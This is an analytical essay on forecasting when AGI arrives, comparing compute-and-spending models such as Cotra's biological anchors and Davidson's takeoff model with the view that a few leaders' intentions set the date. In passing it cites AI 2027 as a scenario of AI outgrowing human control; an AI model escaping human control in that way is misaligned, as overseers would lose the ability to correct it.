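# Whether compute and investment or the intent of a few individuals better predicts when AGI arrives

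## The two claims and how to test them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Several of the largest technology companies are trying to build it, and a small field of forecasters tries to predict when they will succeed. These forecasts are called timelines, and each is usually a probability distribution rather than a single year. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how AI might outgrow human control, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their medians (the years by which they gave it an even chance of having arrived) were somewhat later. AGI cannot arrive in the past and might take many decades, so the distribution has a long right tail that pulls the median past the peak.

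Forecasters disagree about when AGI will arrive partly because they disagree about what determines the date. Some hold the "input claim", that the date can be predicted from measurable inputs such as chips, electricity and money. Others hold the "intent claim", that it depends on how badly a few founders, researchers and heads of state want AGI, and on what they choose to do about it.

### The input claim

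A company trains an AI model by repeatedly feeding data through a network of adjustable numbers, checking the output and changing the numbers slightly. Training compute is the total number of additions and multiplications this takes, counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations). Companies record their spending on the chips, data centres and power supply as capital expenditure, meaning spending on assets that last for years. According to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, training compute has grown more than fourfold a year in the era of deep learning, and each tenfold increase has brought a steady gain across many tests.

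In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) split the forecasting problem into two questions: how much compute will exist at a given time, and what will it be able to do? They consider the first more tractable because growth has been steady for a decade or longer. Each year, computing per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold and investment in hardware about 2.5-fold, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold. Multiplying these rates gives the yearly growth of effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better methods. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. If the trend lasts to the end of the decade, developers will have roughly a thousand times the effective compute they have now.

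The strongest form of the input claim is that forecasting AGI's arrival doesn't require knowing who is in charge. Decades ago, the roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated the price of computing and predicted that the first systems approaching human ability would appear in the 2020s. The essayist Gwern (2020) observed in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, just after OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3, that those dates were holding up. OpenAI did not exist when Moravec made his forecast, so he could not have known who would run it. The inputs may even set an upper limit on the date. 80,000 Hours argues that neither investment nor the research workforce can keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030, so either AGI arrives by about then or progress slows.

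The weak point in predicting AGI from compute is the step from compute to capability, which Genewein and colleagues call hard to forecast. They also warn that errors in the separate growth rates compound.

### The intent claim

Only one of those three rates follows anything like a law. The 2.5-fold rise in hardware investment results from decisions by a few executives and their backers, and the intent claim starts from those decisions. On this view, whoever controls the money, the staff and the research direction at the leading developers sets the inputs and then chooses what to do with them.

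*The Scaling Hypothesis* put the cost of training GPT-3 at around $5 million, which was a lot for a research group in 2020 but little for a large company or a government, so plenty of organisations could have afforded it. Gwern nevertheless doubted that many would change their research philosophy, let alone start an arms race, because so few researchers believed that making the same kind of model bigger would keep working. He expected the 2020s to depend on "what investments are made" as well as on the growth of compute. An arms race did follow, so Gwern was right about scaling but underestimated how willing organisations would be to pursue it.

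Daniel Kokotajlo made the opposite mistake. *AI Timelines* (Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil, 2023) is a written debate in which the three compare their forecasts. In it, Kokotajlo admitted having assumed that at least one company would take the fastest route to AGI with gusto. The companies had been slower than that. Kokotajlo now thought the bottleneck for the next five years might be less compute than "schlep [tedious work] & conviction on the part of the labs", but that this pushed the date back by only a few years.

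If companies bought compute purely to maximise profit, an economist could in principle predict their spending without knowing what anyone believed about AGI. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) compares actual spending with such a benchmark and finds that, under its default assumptions, training compute is growing faster than profit alone would justify. The excess could reflect a conviction that AGI is near, but the evidence is weak. Changing one uncertain parameter to a value near the low end of the range that the paper treats as possible makes the current growth rate match this benchmark. Firms may also spend because losing to a competitor would be catastrophic, whether or not they think AGI is near, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues point out in a RAND survey of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

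### What the dates are dates of

Forecasters disagree less about when AGI will arrive once they name their milestones. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI "has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, that "we're there". The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man gave a definition or a test.

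The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses stricter milestones. A company has a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) roughly when it would rather rely only on automated researchers than employ the world's best human team without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think SAR will likely arrive in 2027 and give TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

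Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, sets a much lower bar. His "minimal AGI" is an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and The Decoder reports his odds in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He expected "full AGI", which would cover exceptional feats such as new scientific theories, three to six years after the minimal kind. Legg and the AI Futures Project attach similar odds to the same year but disagree a good deal, because Legg means a machine that matches an ordinary person and the AI Futures Project means one that beats the experts. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reported that Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind founder, expects AGI in two to three years and means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities.

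Milestones can also mark different stages. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it reaches widely used products and when it later begins to have measurable effects on society. Forecasts for different stages can be decades apart. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires people to adopt the machines.

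Forecasters also disagree when they use the same definition. The three debaters of 2023 all forecast the year in which AI could replace 99 percent of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Ajeya Cotra's 13 and Ege Erdil's 40. Erdil gave a compute-based model an even chance of having captured most of what matters, and would have given a forecast close to Cotra's if convinced that it had. The 27-year gap between them therefore came mostly from doubt about the model. A large share of the error in any AGI forecast may likewise come from not knowing how much compute AGI needs, and neither spending data nor knowledge of anyone's intentions can settle that.

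### Causing and predicting

Even if AGI depends on the intent of a few individuals, compute and investment could better predict when it arrives, provided that intent stays much the same. A train needs a driver to reach the terminus, but passengers use the timetable to predict its arrival because the driver's motives rarely change. Intent would help with prediction if it did change, as when drivers go on strike.

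Intent could cause every step toward AGI and still add nothing to a forecast if it hardly varies. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces an argument of this kind to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that the prize for building superintelligent machines was so large that people would stop at nothing to be first. If Vinge was right, human desire drives the whole process and a forecaster can treat it as a constant. Fisher and Severini add that the belief reinforces itself, since anyone who accepts that AGI is coming has a reason to race for it.

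Intent could also vary a great deal and still add nothing to a forecast based on spending, because the spending data already reflect it. A founder with more conviction orders more chips, which then appear in the company's accounts. Sarma and colleagues describe the big technology firms' spending, which they put at more than $300 billion a year, as an implicit forecast of AGI, but a partly circular one, because the firms that invest the most also tend to announce the earliest dates. Someone who uses both a chief executive's prediction and that company's capital expenditure as evidence may be counting one belief twice.

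So the test is this. Once a forecaster knows the curves, does information about people's intentions reduce the forecast error? Let *T* be the arrival date, *C* the data on compute and spending, and *I* the information about intentions. A standard identity in probability theory splits up the uncertainty that remains after the forecaster has seen the curves:

Var(*T* | *C*) = E[Var(*T* | *C*, *I*) | *C*] + Var(E[*T* | *C*, *I*] | *C*)

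The first term on the right is the forecaster's remaining uncertainty after also learning about intentions. The last term is the improvement from learning about them, which is zero whenever that information would never change the expected date, no matter how much those intentions influenced the actual date.

The information also has to be available in advance. A biographer can always find the moment of resolve that led to a breakthrough, but only after the breakthrough has happened. Company leaders' public statements are available in time. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that reading "in six months" as six to eighteen months would have worked well over the previous year and a half, while Todd's own trend extrapolations predicted slower progress than occurred. This supports listening to insiders, but it less clearly supports the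 claim about intent, since a chief executive who makes such a statement has probably also seen results that nobody outside the company has.

### An arrival date in three parts

The test gets sharper if one asks where in the process intent could make a difference. An arrival date is the sum of three things:

arrival date = feasibility date + wait until someone makes a serious attempt + time the attempt takes

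The feasibility date is the earliest date at which the necessary inputs are available and affordable. The most useful reading of "affordable" is that some existing organisation could pay for them if it wanted to. Any delay because no such organisation wants to pay counts as part of the wait.

The input claim is mainly about the feasibility date, but it also requires the other two terms, the wait before someone starts and the length of the attempt, to be short or at least predictable. Its defenders argue that with many rich competitors and a large prize, somebody will start soon after AGI becomes possible, and the attempt will take about as long as building the data centres and running the training. Technological determinism, the old idea that inventions come when conditions are ripe, whoever the inventors are, implies that the wait is always short.

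The intent claim is that a few individuals affect both how long a feasible approach goes untried and what happens once someone tries it. If few people believe in an approach, it can go unused for years after it becomes affordable. Once an attempt is under way, its leaders can speed it up, underfund it or stop it. A forecast based only on compute and investment trends would then correctly predict when AGI becomes feasible but not when it arrives.

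The terms are not quite independent, because past orders paid for the factories that make today's chips cheap. At the growth rates from Genewein and colleagues, effective compute grows 11.25-fold a year, or a thousandfold in a little under three years. If spending stayed flat, the rate would drop to 1.5 × 3 = 4.5-fold a year, and the same gain would take about four and a half years. The true delay would probably be longer, since researchers need compute to find better algorithms. Decisions about money thus affect the feasibility date itself, and a forecaster who extrapolates the spending curve is implicitly forecasting those decisions.

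Many of the largest AI organisations have made AGI a concrete target, so the wait for someone to attempt it is largely over. We still don't know when AGI will become feasible or how long the attempt will take. Lifland and colleagues give a 2027 date for SAR "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", but in the same post they urge an industry-wide pause. Their date doesn't cover the case where developers follow that advice, so whether developers intend to slow down matters for the forecast.

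### How forecasters go about it

Compute models are one of several forecasting methods. The table follows the survey by Sarma and colleagues, with a last column added to show where human choices affect each method. Language models drafted most of the survey, and the RAND team then checked their drafts.

| Method | What forecasters use | Central date and milestone | Where intent enters |
|---|---|---|---|
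| Expert survey | Researchers' judgement | 2047, machines better than people at every task (2023 survey) | Unstated, inside each answer |
| Prediction platform | Pooled estimates or bets | About 2033 on Metaculus, with a lower bar than many definitions of AGI | Unstated, but participants revise quickly after news |
| Compute model | Compute needed against compute available | About 2050 in Cotra's 2020 model; about 2030 with newer trend data | As an assumed growth rate of spending |
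| Trend extrapolation | Test scores, length of tasks AI can finish | Week-long projects by the late 2020s, or by early 2027 at the faster recent pace | Assumed to stay as it was |
| Scenario | A story told step by step | 2027 as the most likely year in *AI 2027* | As explicit choices |

In surveys, small changes in wording shift the answer by decades, and older expert predictions tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they were made. Forecasting platforms have good records on short-term questions, but those records may not carry over to an unprecedented event. Trend extrapolators cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

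Compute models have the clearest mechanism, but their forecasts depend on how much compute AGI requires. Cotra's 2020 model based its estimate of that on the human brain, and modest changes to the estimate shift the date by decades. Newer models estimate the requirement in other ways. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI that the leading company would value more for coding than its entire human software staff. They had originally estimated the compute it needs from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Nobody knows what task length would be enough, so they also tried using AI companies' revenue and the speed-up that AI gives software engineers, and preferred the speed-up.

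Scenario writers are the only forecasters in the table who have to describe specific decisions. *AI 2027* has two endings from roughly the same premises, one a race and the other a slowdown. However, a scenario cannot measure how much such a choice shifts the date, because its writers decide that too. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to ask conditional questions instead, such as how the timeline would change if investment, strategy or diplomacy changed. The answers would bear directly on the intent claim. They also find that the field has almost no resolved forecasts for checking any method, and there can be none for AGI itself until it arrives. The two claims therefore have to be tested on technologies that already exist and on AI forecasts whose dates have passed.

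## How a compute curve is turned into a date

In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra when human-level AI would arrive. She estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, then projected how much compute a developer could afford in each later year. Her forecast is the year when the affordable amount reaches the required amount. Strictly, it is a forecast of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Hers became the standard compute model, and Scott Alexander, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, explained it for general readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

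The affordable amount is a product of four things:

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × length of the training run × algorithmic progress

Spending is what a developer will pay for the hardware, and the third term covers how long that hardware works on one model. Better algorithms count as extra compute, although strictly they lower the amount needed. If *g* is the factor by which the whole product grows each year, then

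years until the crossing = log(FLOP needed ÷ FLOP available now) ÷ log(*g*)

Cotra used biology to estimate the FLOP needed, which is why people call the model "biological anchors". The growth rate comes from chip prices, company budgets and research.

### Estimating the compute needed

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the human brain's computation at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She assumed that an AI would need ten times as much, because AI designs in 2020 looked less refined than the brain's. That gives 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the computation an AI does in place of one second of human thought.

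Training costs far more than running, because the network has to practise. Cotra's formula for it is

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *KP*^α

*F* is the 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. *P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. Cotra estimated it at about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses, by assuming roughly the same ratio of computation to parameters as in the largest networks of the time. *K* and α describe how the amount of data needed grows with the size of the network, so *KP*^α is the number of training examples.

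*H* is the "horizon length", the number of subjective seconds in each example. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, describes it as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change made the system better or worse. The horizon is close to a single word for writing grammatical English, but might be months for running a business.

Because *H* multiplies everything else, the compute requirement is uncertain by the same factor as *H*. A one-second horizon requires about 10³¹ FLOP, an hour-long horizon about 4 × 10³⁴, and a year-long horizon about 3 × 10³⁸. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and thought that anything from one second to several years was plausible.

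She therefore split the brain estimate into three and added three other anchors.

| Anchor | Where the estimate comes from | Median FLOP needed with 2020 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ |
| Short horizon | Brain-like network, short training examples | 10³¹ |
| Genome | Brain-like computation, as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ |
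| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, longer examples | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long horizon | Brain-like network, very long examples | 10³⁸ |
| Evolution | Computation in all animals since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

The six anchors' medians span thirteen orders of magnitude. Cotra gave most weight to the three horizon anchors and reserved 10 percent for the possibility that all six were much too low.

The evolution anchor has drawn the most ridicule, partly because nematode worms account for nearly all of the computation. It is also unclear how much the count should include. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists the criticisms and how much each would change the estimate. If developers also had to simulate the environment in which animals evolved, one estimate would rise to 10⁴⁵ FLOP and another, based on simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule, to 10⁶⁰.

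Alexander returned to the model in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, and argued that the odd anchors barely affect the date, because the highest and lowest cancel out and the estimate for a brain-like network with a horizon of hours to days is near the average. Even if so, this is a weak defence of the method, since nothing guaranteed that the odd anchors would balance. Alexander himself allows that it may have been luck.

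### Projecting the compute available

Cotra's best guess was that someone would spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025. At her estimate of 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, that would buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. She assumed spending would then double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP, a ceiling she based on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. She also assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for training every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, up to a limit.

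The medium-horizon anchor, for example, starts at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, and Cotra assumed that better algorithms could cut this by at most a factor of a thousand, to 3 × 10³¹. Affordable compute grows 1.87-fold a year, combining 1.41-fold from spending and 1.32-fold from falling prices. It reaches the lower figure in the mid-2040s, about when spending hits its ceiling. Compute reaches some anchors earlier and others much later or never, and the weighted median date is about 2050.

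The resulting date is an estimate of when AGI becomes feasible, not when it arrives. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, quotes Cotra on this in his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). She was estimating when the compute would be within reach of "some AI project" if trends in prices, algorithms and spending continued as usual. She expected the model to overstate the chances of arrival by 2025, because data, testing or regulation might still cause delays. She expected it to understate the chances for 2075, because somebody would probably have found another way by then.

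Cotra predicted the spending term rather well, although it stands for a decision and so might seem the hardest term to predict. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, cost about $400 million, or two-fifths of Cotra's $1 billion figure. By comparison, the median forecast in a large 2022 tournament was $35 million for the most expensive training run by 2024.

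### AI that speeds up AI research

In Cotra's model, the inputs grow on a fixed schedule. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a successor in which AI itself speeds up that growth. His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, describe the feedback loops. Better AI automates more tasks, which raises its economic value and draws in more investment, which pays for better AI. Better AI also automates part of the research on chips, which makes compute cheaper, and part of the research on algorithms, which reduces the number of FLOPs needed for a given capability.

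To run these loops, Davidson had to estimate how much automation a given amount of effective compute allows. He measured automation by the share of tasks AI could do, weighted by what people earn from them. His central estimate was that going from 1 percent of tasks to 20 percent takes two orders of magnitude more effective compute, and going from 20 percent to all of them takes another four. He also assumed that doubling the inputs to software research yields 1.25 doublings in efficiency, so research by AI compounds. According to Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten, Davidson expected AI to go from 20 to 100 percent of tasks in about three years and to become significantly superhuman within another year.

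Human intentions play a small part in this model. Spending jumps at "wake-up", Davidson's term for the point when investors and governments realise that AI could generate tens of trillions of dollars a year. That realisation follows from what AI can already do, so it doesn't depend on an unusually determined founder. People's eagerness after wake-up also makes little difference. In a version of the model with newer data, raising the growth of chip spending after wake-up from 19 to 40 percent a year brings the final climb forward by about four months.

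Accounting for the feedback from AI speeding up its own development moved the median date for AGI from 2053 (Alexander's figure for Cotra's model) to 2043. Alexander points out on Astral Codex Ten that this feedback cannot explain why forecast dates have since moved so much earlier, because as of February 2026 AI had barely begun to speed up its own development. The error was therefore in inputs other than this feedback.

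### John Crox's report card

In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025, and most of the results also apply to Cotra's model. According to Astral Codex Ten's account, both forecasters' estimates of willingness to spend and FLOP per dollar were close to the measured values, but both had ignored the length of training runs. Together, these three physical inputs grew 3.6-fold a year.

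The large error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra and Davidson had assumed would be about 1.3-fold a year. The measured rate was 3-fold. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold they had expected. Physical compute alone grew as fast as they had expected compute and algorithms to grow together.

A simple example shows what this does to a date. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Suppose AGI takes 10³⁵, a little more than the medium-horizon anchor, so that the gap is twelve orders of magnitude. At 3.6-fold a year the gap closes in 12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6), or about 22 years, which is 2042. At 10.7-fold it closes in about 12 years, which is 2032. (Cotra's own median was later than 2042 because she had spending slow down after 2025. From then on her settings multiply to only about 2.4-fold a year.)

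Cotra had warned that this was the input she had spent the least time on. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers could not yet aim at it directly, the way they can aim at a narrow benchmark.

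Her adjustment added less error than the source estimate did. A halving every 16 months is about 1.7-fold a year, and at that rate the gap in the example closes in 18 years instead of 22. At the measured 3-fold rate it closes in 13, and the faster growth of physical compute shortens that by one more year. Alexander attributes the source's lower rate to researchers having already made most of the easy gains on AlexNet's task. Later work found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between an easy task and a hard one, and frontier AI is a hard task.

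Alexander concludes that correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to today's. That holds for the simple division, but her full model would also have needed a higher limit on algorithmic gains. She allowed the medium-horizon anchor a thousandfold improvement, which at 3-fold a year is used up in a little over six years, in 2026. After that, only higher spending and cheaper chips close the gap, and the crossing stays in the mid-2040s.

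The date from Davidson's model also depends on a judgement about how much compute is required. With Epoch AI's data, Crox got a date of about 2030, which Alexander says fits the current mood. In the interactive version, faster growth alone moves the automation of the whole economy from 2040 only to late 2034. Lowering the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP moves it to 2032, and the two changes together give late 2028, before any allowance for a slowdown in spending. Growth rates are at least roughly measured, but the lower requirement comes from a guess that the AI of late 2024 could already do about 2.5 percent of AI research, rather than from a comparison with the brain.

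### How few inputs carry the result

The blogger Nostalgebraist saw much of this early. His main complaint was that Cotra's elaborate report depended essentially on one assumption, that Moore's law, the steady fall in the cost of computing, would continue. He added, almost in passing, that her forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander rejected the complaint about Moore's law but accepted the larger lesson that a model with many parts can depend on one or two of them. Karnofsky had conceded something close to this on his blog, Cold Takes, where he called Cotra's forecast the most informative he knew of but said its many assumptions made it less reliable.

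Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Cotra's model for using a wide distribution for the compute needed but single values for the rates at which prices fell and algorithms improved. This made the forecast overconfident, with less than a 10 percent chance given to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026. Sarma and colleagues now want outsiders to challenge the core assumptions of influential compute models and publish sensitivity analyses, as happens with climate models.

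A tenfold error in the compute needed shifts the date by 1 ÷ log₁₀(*g*) years, where *g* is the yearly growth factor of effective compute. That is 1.8 years when effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year and about one year when it grows 10.7-fold. While growth stays fast, even a large error in estimating the brain's compute shifts the date by only a few years, but the same error shifts it further if growth slows.

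Large disagreements about the requirement still matter. Kokotajlo changed each parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he thought more likely and got a median of about 2030. He had in mind a requirement of around 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, a hundred thousand times less than the medium-horizon anchor. Even with Cotra's own slow growth rates, a developer could afford that in about 2031. So a forecaster can get to 2030 either by correcting the growth rates or by leaving them wrong and lowering the requirement. If AGI does arrive around 2030, we won't be able to tell from the date alone which forecaster understood the process.

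### The objection from new paradigms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole method in December 2021. Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes him at length. Cotra's parameters describe a brain-sized network that learns by gradient descent, the standard method of training a network through small adjustments. Yudkowsky thought that whoever built AGI would probably use something else, so her numbers might describe properties that the first AGI doesn't have. He also cited "Platt's law", the joke that any forecast puts strong AI thirty years away, which fits Cotra's 2020 forecast of 2050.

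In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defends using the model to set a rough latest date for AGI. If a brute-force method would work and developers will be able to afford it by some year, then AGI should arrive by about that year, whether through that method or a cheaper one. On this argument, a new paradigm could only make AGI arrive earlier. His *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* shows that Cotra had made the same argument in her report, although she treated her median as a rough central estimate after allowing for errors that would make it too early.

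Yudkowsky answered that a method sets no limit if it doesn't work. He suspected that the GPT design, scaled up as Cotra imagined, would stall not far beyond GPT-3, at roughly the level one might expect of a GPT-4. That suspicion has held up badly, since today's models are far better than GPT-4 and descend from the same design, with reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning added.

A better reason to doubt the upper limit is that somebody has to pay for the training run. In the medium-horizon case, the crossing comes when a single run costs about 1 percent of American GDP, or some $400 billion. Cotra argues that by the time a route is affordable, "it is plausible that somebody develops it", which is an assumption about what people will choose to do. An upper limit on when AGI becomes feasible doesn't limit how long it takes before someone attempts it, and at that price there may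 be only a handful of candidates.

People disagree about whether a new paradigm has arrived. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander counts two breaks in the trends. Training runs began to grow faster around 2010, which Cotra knew about, and in 2024 companies began to let models reason for longer before answering. He judges the second too small to be the upheaval that Yudkowsky had predicted, but his critics reply that it was that kind of change. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Cotra's formula includes only training compute, so it leaves out gains from longer reasoning. Others answer that a model that reasons for long enough soon costs more than a human worker, so developers can scale up reasoning much less than training.

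Yudkowsky had a second argument that doesn't depend on who is right about this. If existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, ambitious researchers would look for better ones and probably find them first, so AGI would come before 2050 either way. This is an argument from intent because it relies on how hard people will try, and its prediction was in the right direction when the compute model's was not.

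### How much credit the model deserves

Yudkowsky has since called Cotra's report obviously wrong even when it came out, and says it reflects badly on Open Philanthropy, which he believes let it guide funding. Defenders reply that many people in the same circles expected AGI even later, that the report recorded advisers with shorter timelines, and that Cotra moved her own median to 2040 within two years. Kokotajlo says he built on her work. Yudkowsky finds this strange because the same spreadsheet can produce 2030 as easily as 2050, and he asks why not admit that the intuition came first. Kokotajlo answers that playing with the model changed his intuitions, though he grants that they still play a central part.

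Cotra's and Yudkowsky's forecasts are hard to compare because Yudkowsky published no odds. Karnofsky could only infer from Yudkowsky's dialogue that his median lay somewhere between 2025 and 2040. A forecaster who gave even odds to the dates now thought likely would have done about five times better than Cotra, who gave them 10 percent. That is a clear lead but not an enormous one. No one can settle the matter until AGI arrives, but on present evidence Yudkowsky was nearer the truth about the date. Cotra's forecast is the one whose inputs other people could check. Within five years Crox could identify the input that had failed and measure by how much. It was the rate at which researchers would find better methods, not the chips or the money.

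Newer models still extrapolate from compute growth but no longer use the human brain to estimate how much compute AGI needs. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) instead uses the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Both this "time horizon" and training compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Cotra treated algorithmic progress as separate from spending, but Whitfill and colleagues assume that investment in compute also produces better algorithms. Under this assumption, time horizons lengthen in proportion to the growth of compute. Their model excludes the possibility that AI could keep improving its own software without more hardware, which would weaken this link.

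On that assumption, if spending on hardware stopped growing, cheaper chips and longer training runs would still raise compute about 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, and time horizons would lengthen at little more than a quarter of their present pace.

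## Who decides how fast spending on compute grows

A forecaster can split the growth of effective compute into a part from spending and a part from better technology. The two growth factors multiply, so the split has to use their logarithms, which add. This means counting how many of each year's doublings come from each factor.

Genewein and colleagues also give a growth rate of about 4-fold a year for the compute in the largest training runs, which falls between the 2.5-fold yearly growth in hardware investment and the roughly tenfold growth in effective compute. Dividing 4 by 2.5 leaves 1.6-fold a year for better chips and heavier use of them, such as longer training runs. Dividing 10 by 4 leaves 2.5-fold a year for better algorithms.

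| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on hardware | 2.5 | 0.40 | 40% |
| Better hardware and heavier use of it | 1.6 | 0.20 | 20% |
| Better algorithms | 2.5 | 0.40 | 40% |
| Effective compute | 10 | 1.00 | 100% |

About 40 percent of the growth therefore comes from companies deciding to spend more. For physical compute alone, the figure is two-thirds. The unrounded rates give similar shares of 38 percent for spending, 17 for hardware and 45 for algorithms. Spending's share is also about 40 percent in the Epoch AI measurements that Crox used, but this is a weak check because Genewein and colleagues also draw on Epoch AI's data.

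Recent company accounts show spending growing more slowly than 2.5-fold a year. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, reports that capital expenditure by Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta will probably exceed $720 billion in 2026, nearly three times as much as two years earlier. That is about 1.7-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), capital expenditure at the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023, or roughly 1.6-fold a year. Growth was a little faster in the latest quarter. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, found that the same four companies spent 84 percent more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before.

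Capital expenditure also pays for buildings and, at Amazon, warehouses, so it isn't a direct measure of investment in AI chips. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their compute faster than the world total has grown, and that most AI compute probably still goes elsewhere. The two companies can keep gaining share for a few years, but after that their growth depends on how fast the total supply grows. For them to keep up their present pace, total spending would then have to grow faster than it does now, from a level already near $1 trillion a year.

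### What a freeze in spending would cost

Suppose AGI needs a thousand times today's effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that takes three years. If spending stays flat, growth falls to fourfold a year (1.6-fold from physical compute times 2.5-fold from algorithmic progress), and it takes about five years. If algorithmic progress also slows in proportion to the growth of physical compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, it takes almost nine.

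| Yearly growth in spending | Years needed if algorithms are unaffected | Years needed if algorithms slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold, the ten-year trend | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.7-fold, the four companies' pace since 2024 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| None | 5.0 | 8.8 |

In this example, a freeze delays AGI by two to six years compared with the ten-year trend, depending on what share of algorithmic progress comes from compute. A freeze in yearly purchases would probably take effect more slowly, because chips from earlier years keep working. Alphabet, Google's parent company, generally expects its servers to last six years. If purchases had been growing 2.5-fold a year and then stayed level, the stock of working chips, valued at cost, would still rise about 3.6-fold over the next five years.

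### The companies that pay

Five companies together plan to spend as much as $828 billion in 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. That is not far below what the United States spends on defence.

| Company | Capital expenditure planned for 2026 | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | 26.6% |
| Alphabet | up to $205 billion | 24.8% |
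| Microsoft | about $170 billion | 20.5% |
| Meta | up to $145 billion | 17.5% |
| SpaceX (which includes xAI) | up to $88 billion | 10.6% |

Ownership of existing chips is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

The owners of compute don't use all of it for their own models. Google's chips serve Google DeepMind, Google's other products and outside customers of its cloud business, as Epoch AI notes. Anthropic, a leading developer, rents nearly all of its compute. According to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), it spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Other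 companies buy the chips and build the data centers, so some of the spending that results from Anthropic's decisions appears in their accounts.

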